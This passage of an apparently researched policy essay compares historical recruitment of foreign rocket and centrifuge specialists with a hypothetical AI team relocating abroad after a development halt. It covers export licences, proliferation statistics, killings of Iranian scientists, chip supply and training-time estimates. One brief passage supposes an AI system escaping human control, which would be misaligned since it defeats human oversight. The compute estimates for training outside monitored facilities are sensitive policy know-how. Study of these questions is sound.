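However, US export rules require citizens and permanent residents to get a licence to support certain kinds of foreign work, wherever they are and even if they export nothing. The rules cover nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, missiles, and military intelligence work for listed countries. In October 2022 the Commerce Department extended the rules to cover help with making advanced chips in China. Separate rules require a licence to help foreigners design or build weapons.

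Ordinary research on a commercial AI model in Britain does not fall clearly into any of these categories. The US government might try to stretch them, as it arguably did in June, when it cited a rule about military intelligence in particular countries to restrict foreigners everywhere. It could also write a new rule or use its power to refuse passports. An American already working in London could ignore a licence requirement for as long as Britain declined to extradite them, but might be unable to go home safely.

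Foreign employees would have less to lose by leaving. Most could return to their own countries, and the rules on citizens' work abroad would no longer apply to them once they gave up any permanent US residence. The June directive gave them a new reason to go by barring them from using models that some had presumably helped to build. Rozenshtein warned that such controls would make it very difficult for American companies to recruit foreign talent. Qian Xuesen announced his resignation from Caltech two weeks after the army withdrew his clearance. Anthropic's foreign staff regained access to Mythos 5 after two weeks, and nobody has reported how many considered leaving.

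## What hosts gained and which home-state responses worked

Some hosts had a working rocket or centrifuge within two years of taking in foreign specialists, while others got nothing they could use. The table compares the eight cases, with separate rows for most of the hosts. The years run from when the specialists arrived or started work. "None possible" means Germany had no government of its own at the time.

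| Specialists and host | Size of group | Voluntary or forced | What the host already had | Result | Years to result | Home state's response | Third states' response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German rocket engineers, United States | About 120 | Voluntary, but in custody at first | Strong industry, little money for missiles until 1950 | Redstone missile flew in 1953 | 8 | None possible | Rival offers from Soviet recruiters |
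| German rocket engineers, Soviet Union | 177 | Mostly forced | Able designers, heavy funding | V-2 launches in 1947 | 1 | None possible | US Army evacuated specialists first |
| German rocket engineers, France | About 100 | Voluntary | Some industry, less money | Véronique research rocket | About 5 | None possible | None known |
| Qian Xuesen, China | 1 | Under a deportation order, but willing | No missile industry, Soviet missiles from 1957 | Copy of Soviet R-2 flew in 1960 | 5 | Exit ban for five years | Soviet missiles and advisers |
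| German rocket engineers, Egypt | About 20 | Voluntary | Weak industry | No usable missile | None in 7 | Job offers, no recall law | Israeli threats and bombs, US arms talks |
| Centrifuge team, Soviet Union | 60 to 100, including Russians | Partly forced | Physicists, large atomic project | Centrifuge separated uranium in 1948 | 2 | None possible | None known |
| Gernot Zippe, United States | 1 | Voluntary | Advanced nuclear industry | Copy of Soviet centrifuge | 2 | Two years in a Soviet transit camp | None known |
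| A. Q. Khan, Pakistan | 1, plus suppliers | Voluntary | Young nuclear programme | Secret enrichment plant | A few | Surveillance, late trial | Reported US request for Dutch restraint |
| German centrifuge experts, Iraq | A handful | Voluntary, working from Germany | Imported equipment, few skilled staff | Tests of single machines | No useful output by 1991 | Brief detention, later prosecution | Bombing in 1991 |
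| OTRAG, Zaire and Libya | A company | Voluntary | Empty land, no rocket industry | Test flights, no satellite | Never | Aid offer to Zaire, pressure on the company | Soviet, French and Angolan pressure on Zaire |
| Soviet missile engineers, North Korea | 64 stopped, others uncertain | Voluntary, partly deceived | Its own Scud production | Unknown | Unknown | Airport arrests, diplomatic threat | Grants for civilian work in Russia |
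| Manus, Singapore | Core team | Voluntary | Offices, visas, access to investors | Product continued, sale to Meta failed | Product already existed | Exit bans, order to cancel the sale | US inquiry into an earlier investment |
| Anthropic, Britain | Nobody moved | Offer only | About 200 Anthropic staff | No known result | None | Defence ban and export order, for other reasons | None known |

### Recruits and industry

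The Soviet Union and the United States got the quickest results. Both had factories, laboratories and engineers who could take over the recruits' work. Egypt and Zaire had little industry and got neither a usable missile nor a satellite launcher. This suggests that recruits help most when the host already has strong industry and its own engineers.

Industrial capacity does not explain the results in three cases. The United States had more industry than any other country in 1945, but it got little from von Braun's team for five years because it was not funding large missiles. China had no missile industry when Qian arrived, and Pakistan had to buy many of its centrifuge parts abroad, yet both succeeded.

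Foreign governments gave China and Pakistan much of what their recruited scientists could not. The Soviet Union gave China complete missiles. *Importing the Bomb* (Kroenig 2009) reports that China gave Pakistan highly enriched uranium, enrichment technology and a weapon design between 1981 and 1986. Chinese technicians stayed to help with the enrichment plant until it was fully operational. Khan had started Pakistan's enrichment work before the Chinese aid, but he deserves less credit for the bomb than his fame suggests.

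A quick result also does not show that the recruits saved much time, since a strong host might have managed almost as quickly alone. Union Carbide's forecasts for centrifuge plants implied that foreign knowledge was essential only to a poor country. If so, the weakest hosts would have the most to gain, provided they could also get equipment and run the programme well. Pakistan did both, but Libya failed despite help from Khan's network.

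Kroenig's study is the best statistical evidence on how much industry matters compared with foreign help. It covers 156 countries from 1945 to 2000, nine of which acquired nuclear weapons. Twelve countries received "sensitive nuclear assistance", meaning that another state supplied weapons-grade material, helped design or build a weapon, or helped build a plant that could produce such material.

His model estimates how each factor changes the risk that a state without nuclear weapons will acquire them in a given year. With other factors held constant, assistance multiplied the risk by about eight. Among the 18 countries with weapons programmes, it multiplied the risk by about four. Industrial capacity multiplied it by about thirty. He counted a country as having that capacity if it made its own steel and could generate more than 5,000 megawatts of electricity.

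These estimates are imprecise because so few states built a bomb, and only three of those, China, Israel and Pakistan, had received assistance. The 95 per cent confidence interval calculated from Kroenig's results runs from about twice the risk to nearly thirty times. He also compared recipients with similar states that had received no help, and found an even larger effect. But suppliers may have chosen governments that were already determined to get the bomb, and his data do not measure determination directly.

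Kroenig's study supports the view that industry matters more than foreign help, but it provides little evidence about individual recruits. Kroenig counted help from governments, which can send whole plants as well as people, and excluded missiles and scientific exchanges. He also did not test whether assistance helps industrial states more than others.

The political scientist Alexander Montgomery is more sceptical about assistance. As Kroenig summarises his 2005 argument, states that receive it will still struggle without the tacit knowledge gained through long experience of running a weapons programme. Montgomery later argued that assistance can even slow a programme down. This could happen if imported designs lead a government to choose a technology its engineers cannot yet operate.

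Kroenig's data are compatible with much of this. Nine of his twelve recipients had no bomb by 2000, though North Korea tested one in 2006. Assistance can greatly raise a state's chance of success even if failure remains more likely. *Supply to Deny*, an article in the Journal of Global Security Studies, objects instead that studies like Kroenig's overshadow the ways supplying nuclear technology has helped prevent proliferation.

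Management may explain why hosts with similar resources got different results. The political scientist Jacques Hymans argues in *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* (2012) that nuclear programmes do better when leaders respect scientists' professional judgement, and worse when they rule by threats and political interference. Iraq fits this argument well, since its centrifuge experts feared their superiors and had reason to hide bad news. But fear does not always ruin a programme, as the Soviet atomic project produced a bomb in four years under Beria.

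### Bans, prosecutions, jobs and pressure on hosts

Exit bans worked best when the home state caught people before they could pass on what the host wanted. After Russian police stopped the engineers from Miass, no other large group of missile experts is known to have tried to leave. But Russia had also threatened to suspend relations with North Korea, and foreign grants soon gave other specialists a reason to stay. China's exit ban on the Manus founders helped to undo the sale to Meta, but the investors' interests in China might have been enough to undo it without the ban.

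The bans on Qian and Zippe were temporary and failed, because both men's hosts were too far behind for the delay to matter.

Prosecutors acted too late against both Khan and Schaab, who had already passed on what they knew. The convictions may have discouraged other engineers, but nobody can count how many turned down jobs because of them. Unlike Khan, who had left before he was prosecuted, Anthropic still had its business in the United States, and it obeyed the Commerce Department's order within hours when threatened with prosecution.

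There is somewhat better evidence that offering scientists work helped. Senior German rocket engineers left Egypt as jobs became available at home, although Egypt was also running out of money. Russian scientists with Western grants were less willing than others to consider working for states such as Iran, though the grants may not have been the reason.

Job offers also have the advantage of not making specialists afraid to come home. West Germany could make attractive offers because it was willing to pay for rocket work itself. A government that wants to stop a whole field of research largely lacks that option.

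Pressure on a host works when the host needs something from the governments applying it. Zaire depended on several of the governments that wanted OTRAG gone, and it cancelled the lease, though it is impossible to say which of them persuaded Mobutu. Libya depended less on the West and kept Kayser longer. North Korea promised in 1993 not to employ Russian specialists, but other governments had no reliable way to check.

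### Violence and the killings of June 2025

Israel's campaign against the engineers in Egypt is part of a much longer history of attacks. In Georgia Tech's *Nuclear Scientists Have Long Been Targets in Covert Ops*, the political scientists Jenna Jordan and Rachel Whitlark describe their collection of nearly 100 cases of targeting from 1944 to 2025. They define targeting as capturing, threatening, injuring or killing scientists to stop an adversary from acquiring weapons of mass destruction. At least four countries (the United States, Israel, Britain and the Soviet Union) have targeted scientists working on nine national nuclear programmes.

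The total therefore includes the seizure of German scientists at the end of the Second World War and is not a count of assassinations. In a talk at the Notre Dame International Security Center, Whitlark identified 48 killings. One of the other cases closely resembles Israel's attacks on the Germans in Egypt. In 1980 the Mossad allegedly bombed the home and company of Mario Fiorelli, an Italian engineer, to warn Europeans against working for Iraq.

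Jordan and Whitlark conclude that targeting scientists may delay a nuclear programme but is unlikely to end it, and could strengthen a government's desire for the bomb. Egypt, Iran and Iraq have been the most frequent targets since 1950 and none of them has built a bomb, but this does not prove that targeting worked. Governments also used sanctions, sabotage or bombing against some of these programmes, and Egypt failed to get the nuclear assistance it sought from the Soviet Union and China.

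On 13 June 2025 Israel began a large air campaign against Iran. The Israeli military said the first wave killed nine nuclear scientists, and Joshua Zarka, Israel's ambassador to France, later said at least 14 had been killed (Arab News, *Israel killed at least 14 scientists in an unprecedented attack on Iran’s*, 2025). Israel had seldom admitted to such attacks before, but it claimed responsibility for these at once.

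The Institute for Science and International Security's *Significance of the Targeted Nuclear Scientists in the 12-Day War* identifies 19 people who were killed. Eleven were on a list published by the Israeli military, and nine of those had worked on Amad, Iran's nuclear weapons programme, which officially ended in 2003 or 2004. The institute found no evidence linking the eight who were not on the list to Amad or its successor. One of the eight was the wife of a listed scientist, and another, an AI expert, may have died because a neighbouring building exploded. Probably fewer than 19 of the dead, therefore, were weapons scientists Israel meant to kill.

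The killings of Iranian scientists show what happens when a programme loses its experts. They are weaker evidence of whether violence drives foreign recruits away, because the Iranians were already in their own country, while a German engineer in Cairo could escape the danger by going home.

The institute argues that Iran will find this loss much harder to repair than earlier ones. The eleven scientists were 60 years old on average, and Iran's secrecy probably meant that only a few people knew how all the parts of a weapon fitted together. Israel also destroyed a copy of the programme's archive and used social media to threaten a much larger group of scientists. The institute's argument is plausible, since American bomb designers told MacKenzie and Spinardi that judgement takes a long time to acquire.

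Ten of the eleven, however, had held university posts, which gave them years to train successors. Mark Fitzpatrick, a former American diplomat quoted by Arab News, expected less qualified substitutes to "get the job done eventually". At least three of the eleven had earned doctorates in Russia, which again shows that expertise can spread through study abroad as well as recruitment.

Zarka claimed that the killings had set Iran back by "quite a number of years", but American intelligence estimates suggest a much shorter delay. Before the June war, analysts thought Iran would need three to six months to build a bomb, and afterwards nine months to a year, according to *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran’s nuclear programme, sources say*, a May 2026 Reuters report in The Straits Times. That increase of roughly six months includes the effect of destroying or badly damaging three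 enrichment plants, so if the estimates are right, the scientists' deaths can account for only part of it.

In 2026 Israel extended the killings to more junior people. An Israeli security source said the targets included "the ranks that could replace them" (quoted in Salem and Shalev, 2026, *Before winding down the war, US and Israel are determined to wipe*). American analysts did not change their estimate after two months of that war. One likely reason is that Iran still had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, enough for ten bombs if enriched further.

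The estimate may also be a poor measure of lost skill. Nicole Grajewski, a specialist on Iran's nuclear programme, told Salem and Shalev that the country could still build a simplified, gun-type bomb, perhaps within one to two years. Such a weapon fires one piece of uranium into another, so it does not need the precisely timed explosions that compress the core of a more advanced bomb. Six of the eleven scientists were experts in those explosions. Their deaths could therefore do more to prevent a compact, reliable warhead than a crude first weapon. David Albright, who runs the institute, said the killings had made it much less certain that an Iranian bomb would work as intended.

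In an earlier killing, in November 2020, a remote-controlled gun killed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, who had led Amad, and many people blamed Israel. Iran's parliament then passed a law requiring more enrichment and less international inspection unless Iran received relief from sanctions (Agahi, 2026, *You can destroy a facility. What about knowledge?*). Iran had been expanding enrichment since the United States left the nuclear agreement in 2018, so the killing, which is often cited as proof that assassination backfires, may have helped the law pass without being the main reason for it.

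Violence could also make more scientists available to recruit. In Fox News' *Slain Iranian nuclear scientists raises alarm over uranium, expertise reaching black market*, Kelsey Davenport of the Arms Control Association warned that if Iran's government collapsed, some of its scientists might sell their expertise abroad. Jim Lamson, a former CIA analyst quoted in the same article, thought fear might make the slain scientists' successors less willing to work on a weapon. Both could happen, since a scientist who is afraid to work in Iran has more reason to look for a job elsewhere.

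Tobey (2012), in *Nuclear scientists as assassination targets*, described such attacks as acts of desperation that states attempt when they see no military or diplomatic option. The 2025 killings do not fit this description because Israel carried them out as part of a military campaign, which also makes their separate effect very hard to measure. *The threat from Isfahan* (Cohen, 2026) reported that in November 2026 the Israeli nuclear expert Ephraim Asculai still thought Iran had the resources to rebuild after a significant delay.

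### Recruits who achieved nothing

Historians know most about recruits who succeeded or caused a scandal. A foreign engineer who spent years on a useless design and went home usually left little trace, and the host did not want to publicize the mistake. A list of famous cases therefore makes recruiting look more effective than it was.

Argentina provides a rare public example of a worthless recruit. Ronald Richter, an Austrian-born physicist, arrived in 1948 and persuaded President Juan Perón that he could produce energy by controlling nuclear fusion, the process that powers the Sun. Perón gave him a laboratory on Huemul Island, in a lake in Patagonia. In March 1951, Perón publicly announced that Richter had succeeded.

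Richter had not achieved fusion. Perón was paying him and had relied on his word, although Argentina had physicists who could have checked the claim. In September 1952 a commission that included one of them, José Antonio Balseiro, inspected the laboratory and found no evidence of fusion. The government closed the project soon afterwards. Few people outside Argentina would have heard of it if Perón had not publicly claimed success in 1951.

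A host usually recruits foreigners because it lacks people with their skills, so it may also lack people who can tell a good recruit from a bad one. Egypt employed Otto Joklik despite his doubtful credentials. In the Soviet Union, however, Korolev and his colleagues could judge the Germans' work and take only what they needed.

Statistical studies reduce the selection problem but do not remove it. Kroenig included countries that received no assistance and recipients that never built a bomb, but he counted a transfer only if at least two sources confirmed it. If secret projects that failed were less likely to leave such evidence, his figures exaggerate the effect of assistance.

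The record of home-state responses probably has the opposite bias, making them look less effective than they were. Khan and Qian became famous partly because the governments they left failed to stop them from helping another state. Engineers who stayed home because they feared prosecution, or who took a better job before a foreign recruiter called, do not appear in any list of cases. Jordan and Whitlark face a similar difficulty in studying threats, since a scientist who quietly gives in has little reason to tell anyone.

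A better study would follow everyone a programme recruited, whatever they went on to do. The personal files from Paperclip and related programmes would be a good place to start, since most of the people in them never became famous.

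## How an AI team differs from a rocket or centrifuge team

Most hosts in this history needed years to turn foreign specialists' knowledge into a working machine. An AI team that brought its model weights could have the finished model running within days if the host already had suitable chips. But the team could not bring the chips, and very few companies make them.

### A finished product in a file

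Khan's stolen centrifuge designs are the nearest earlier equivalent to model weights, but Pakistan still had to buy or make the parts, assemble the machines and learn to run them. Weights are files and need no manufacturing. The same is true of the company's training code and data, which the team would also want.

A team that brought its model's weights would be more valuable to a host on arrival, but might have less leverage later. American engineers needed Zippe much less once he had rebuilt the Soviet centrifuge. A host with a copy of the weights could likewise run the model without the people who trained it, though it would need them, or people like them, to build the next model. The host could also get the weights from a thief, without any researcher moving.

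### Chips from a few suppliers

The need for compute gives the home state an advantage, especially if that state is the United States, which could stop a company from shipping its own chips abroad. A host would have few places to buy new ones, whereas Pakistan had a network of foreign suppliers for centrifuge parts. According to Scher and colleagues, the American company Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, and TSMC in Taiwan makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits. China is the main exception among possible hosts, because it is developing its own chip industry.

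Scher and colleagues also think intelligence services could probably find a data centre with about 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips. They are unsure about one with 1,000, and expect finding one with fewer than 100 would be quite difficult.

### How long a training run would take

Developers measure training in arithmetic operations. The research institute Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that training Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, took about 5 × 10²⁶ of them. Suppose that each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, after allowing for time lost waiting for data. The training time is the total number of operations divided by the number the whole cluster performs each second:

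- With 100,000 chips, 5 × 10²⁶ ÷ (100,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 12.5 million seconds, or about 145 days.
- With 10,000 chips, the same run takes about four years.

The result depends heavily on the assumed speed. Scher and colleagues assume less precise arithmetic and chips that are busy half the time, which implies about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second per H100. They call this "realistic but optimistic". At that speed, 10,000 chips would need about 19 months. They also put the price of 16 H100s at around $500,000 in mid-2025, so 10,000 would have cost about $310 million and 100,000 about $3.1 billion, before buildings and power.

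Better algorithms reduce the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which that number falls by two-thirds each year. ControlAI cites a fall in training costs from $43,000 to $73, which suggests a slower rate. If that fall took about seven years, costs dropped by a factor of about 2.5 a year, partly because hardware got cheaper. Progress is also uneven. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind most current language models, cut the operations needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own.

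The table shows how long a host with 10,000 chips would take to match Grok 4 at the slower chip speed, under three possible rates of improvement.

| When training starts | Efficiency doubles each year | Efficiency triples each year | Efficiency grows fivefold each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| At once | 1,447 days | 1,447 days | 1,447 days |
| After one year | 723 days | 482 days | 289 days |
| After two years | 362 days | 161 days | 58 days |
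| After three years | 181 days | 54 days | 12 days |

At all three rates, a host that waited a year would finish sooner than one that began immediately. If efficiency tripled each year, the host that waited would finish about 2.3 years from now instead of four. A shortage of chips would therefore delay a host without stopping it for good.

However, the host would have matched only an old model. Developers with 100,000 chips would have used the same improvements to build a better model, unless a halt had stopped them. The improvements depend on continuing research. If one country halted, a host could use what researchers elsewhere published. After a worldwide halt, the host's team would have to make most of the discoveries itself, and progress would probably be slower than in the table.

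### Running or improving an existing model

A host needs far fewer chips to run a model than to train one. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so about 25 of them, which would have cost less than $1 million in 2025, could hold the two-terabyte model described at the start of this history. With a few more for the model's working memory, a small group of officials or engineers could use it. Serving millions of customers would take many more.

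Improving the model falls in between. If further training took 1 per cent of the operations used to train Grok 4, the team could finish it in 145 days with 1,000 chips. Those chips would have cost about $31 million, and foreign intelligence services might not find them. The 1 per cent figure is an assumption, and a large improvement could take much more computation.

Scher and colleagues propose an agreement that would ban clusters larger than 16 H100s, or their equivalent, outside monitored facilities. Its other controls would focus on training, because inspectors can more easily check whether someone is training a new model than how someone is using an existing one. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought it was not obvious that running existing models could speed up the creation of superintelligence much. Models have improved since then. A host that obtained a model able to do AI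 research would gain research capacity as well as a product, so controls on training alone would not be enough.

### How quickly the team's knowledge would age

Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. A secret training method could therefore lose its value to a leading Chinese developer within a year, so a one-year exit ban might be enough to protect it.

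A halt would partly undo this advantage. Qian's knowledge went out of date because American engineers kept working without him. If a government stopped all its own developers, they would no longer be replacing the team's methods with better ones. The team's knowledge and any copied weights would then go out of date only as fast as developers in other countries made progress, and hardly at all after a worldwide halt.

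Experience managing a very large training run probably stays useful longer than knowledge of any particular method. In 2025 David Luan, who led an AI laboratory at Amazon, said there were fewer than 150 people he would trust to develop a leading model "with a giant dollar amount of compute". Scher and colleagues put the technical staff of the top companies at about 5,000 and think a few hundred of them are critical. That critical group is small, but larger than the fifty to seventy good bomb designers that MacKenzie and Spinardi's interviewees counted in the United States.

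### Customers and capital

The weapons teams mostly worked for a single customer, the host government. A commercial AI developer has to sell to many customers, and some of the most valuable may be in the country it left. *AI regulation* argues that companies can evade rules cheaply if they sell digital products, but not if they depend on large physical assets inside the regulating country. An AI developer sells a digital product but also needs huge data centres.

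The article's example of successful evasion is Google Books, which scanned books in the United States, where copyright law was more favourable, and still offered the service in Europe. An AI developer could similarly train its models in a permissive country and sell them in a strict one. A government that had ordered a halt would probably not accept this, because it would object to the training itself, and it could ban the product from its market.

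A host might still want the business. Ireland used low taxes and light regulation to attract technology companies, which brought well-paid jobs and exports, while other European countries bore some of the costs. A host government could also make up for lost customers by paying for the work itself. The team would then depend on that government for its income, like the German engineers in Egypt, whose salaries began to arrive late.

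### Do AI researchers move when countries court them?

In October 2026 the New York Times reported that for every 30 Chinese researchers working on AI in the United States, only one person had made the opposite journey (The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026), a reprint). IANS's *China struggles to lure foreign AI talent despite incentives* misreads the figure as a count of researchers moving from the United States to China.

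The figure comes from the Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, a study of more than 10,000 people with papers at the 2025 NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. It compares researchers who earned their first degrees in China and work in the United States with researchers who earned theirs in the United States and work in China. Chinese people who returned home after working in the United States are in neither group.

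The ratio is also lopsided partly because China trains far more people. Hindustan Times' *The two-horse AI talent race* counts 5,903 researchers with first degrees from China and 1,369 with first degrees from the United States. Adjusted for this difference, a Chinese-trained researcher was about seven times as likely to be working in the United States as an American-trained one was to be working in China. The same calculation for 2022, when the unadjusted ratio was 46 to 1, gives about twenty times. The imbalance has therefore shrunk faster than the unadjusted ratios suggest.

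China gained mainly by keeping its own graduates. The share of Chinese-trained researchers who work in China rose from 57 per cent in 2022 to 69 per cent in 2025, and 97 per cent of the researchers working in China had trained there. China now employs 41 per cent of the people in the sample, and the United States employs 34 per cent.

Most leading Chinese AI researchers who had settled in America stayed there. Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, traced 100 leading researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had gone to China and three were elsewhere.

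China has created a K visa for young foreign scientists and engineers and put more of its main research fund into recruitment, according to The Spokesman-Review. Its universities offer bonuses, housing and help for families, and a programme called Qiming recruits for private technology companies (ABC 17 News). In May 2025 the European Commission promised 500 million euros over three years to attract researchers to Europe. The Carnegie study finds that Europe has become slightly more attractive as a workplace since 2022 but keeps only 60 per cent of the researchers it trains, compared with 77 per cent for South Korea.

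These figures may be out of date because many people in the sample chose where to live before the United States cut research funding and introduced a $100,000 fee for new H-1B visas, which companies use to hire skilled foreigners. Times Higher Education's *Top scientists lead growing exodus of Chinese academics from US* (2026) reports that thousands of Chinese researchers are leaving, though it covers every academic field. A few departures can also matter more than the averages suggest. KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics* reports that Yao Shunyu left OpenAI for the Chinese company Tencent, which made him its chief AI scientist.

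People often go where they can do the work they want. Will Wang left Apple in 2018 and later founded a smart-glasses company in Shenzhen. He told CNA's *The new frontier in the US-China AI race* that he would have needed to be in Silicon Valley to lead in AI, but needed to be near China's factories to innovate in hardware. None of the researchers in these studies faced a halt order, so they could turn down a foreign offer and continue their work at home. A halted team would have to change fields or leave. Recruitment schemes that have attracted few people so far could attract many more after a halt.

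### How a halt order changes motives

Some researchers would welcome a halt. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* suggests that AI researchers conditionally pledge to stop dangerous work, modeled on the moratorium in which biologists agreed not to create mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Researchers who shared the government's fears would be less likely to leave, so a host would tend to attract those who thought the danger exaggerated.

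Host governments would also differ in how seriously they took the danger of AI. Egypt had reason to fear Israel's response to its rockets, but no reason to fear that the rockets would act on their own. A government that believed an AI system could escape human control would have good reason to refuse the team, or to let it only run existing models, while one that dismissed the danger would see a chance to overtake a rival that had stopped. The team would therefore most likely end up with colleagues and officials who worried less than average about safety.

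A home state that feared the technology itself would also have more reason to use force. The agreement that Scher and colleagues propose would let members act against any country that tried to build superintelligence, including countries that never joined. Members would normally start with sanctions, asset freezes and visa bans. If these failed, they could sabotage the project with cyberattacks, seize its chips or destroy its data centres.

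Israel threatened and attacked the engineers in Egypt, whereas these measures target hardware. A large data centre is easier to find than a scientist, who can go into hiding. But few governments would bomb a country that had nuclear weapons or a powerful ally, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that there is no political will yet for their agreement. Even a credible threat could backfire if it led the host to hide the project, or to rush and neglect safety.

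### Proposals to pay or restrict AI researchers

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) was an early draft of a global moratorium on dangerous AI development. Scher and colleagues go further by treating AI researchers somewhat as governments treated weapons scientists. Each member country would keep in touch with researchers in fields close to the banned work and punish anyone who broke the rules. The United States and China could interview people who had done such work before, and an international body would coordinate the interviews and could track those people's jobs. Auditors from the United States and China could work inside high-risk organisations. *Article IX*, a parallel draft published with the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would take the auditors from an international agency instead.

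Scher and colleagues cite two precedents for paying researchers: the ISTC's grants to Soviet weapons scientists and Project Overcast, which brought von Braun's team to America. Overcast is a poor precedent for a halt because it paid the engineers to keep building missiles. The ISTC is closer because it paid scientists to do other work.

The best argument for paying AI researchers is that there are so few of them. Paying all 5,000 technical staff $500,000 each would cost governments $2.5 billion a year. That is more than the ISTC has spent in its history, but less than 100,000 H100s cost in 2025. Paying only the 500 most important people would cost $250 million a year. Governments would also have a better idea whom to pay than the donors in Russia did, because several developers publish the names of those who worked on their models. OpenAI listed 470 contributors to GPT-5, for example, though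 Anthropic and xAI have published too little for a similar count.

The researchers would need other work, and the proposed agreement allows AI for particular purposes, such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery. But giving them that work has the same weakness as the ISTC's grants, which helped keep weapons teams together while they did civilian research. The problem could be worse in AI, because a better way to train a medical model might also help someone train a more powerful general one. Some researchers could also refuse the work at any salary, because they wanted to build the most capable systems or thought the halt was a mistake.

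Restrictions would not depend on researchers accepting an offer, but they would affect many people who had done nothing wrong. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and millions have basic technical skills. Scher and colleagues admit that governments could abuse the power to track researchers, but argue that letting a few people control a superintelligence would threaten freedom more. That argument will persuade only those who think superintelligence is likely soon. Restrictions announced in advance could also encourage researchers to leave early, as critics of China's travel controls have argued.

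The draft agreement also uses asylum to help enforce the halt. Members would take in researchers who fled a country to expose secret, banned AI projects, along with their families. Scher and colleagues point to a 1992 American law that offered up to 750 visas to scientists from the former Soviet Union. Members could not, however, host a team that wanted to continue banned work.
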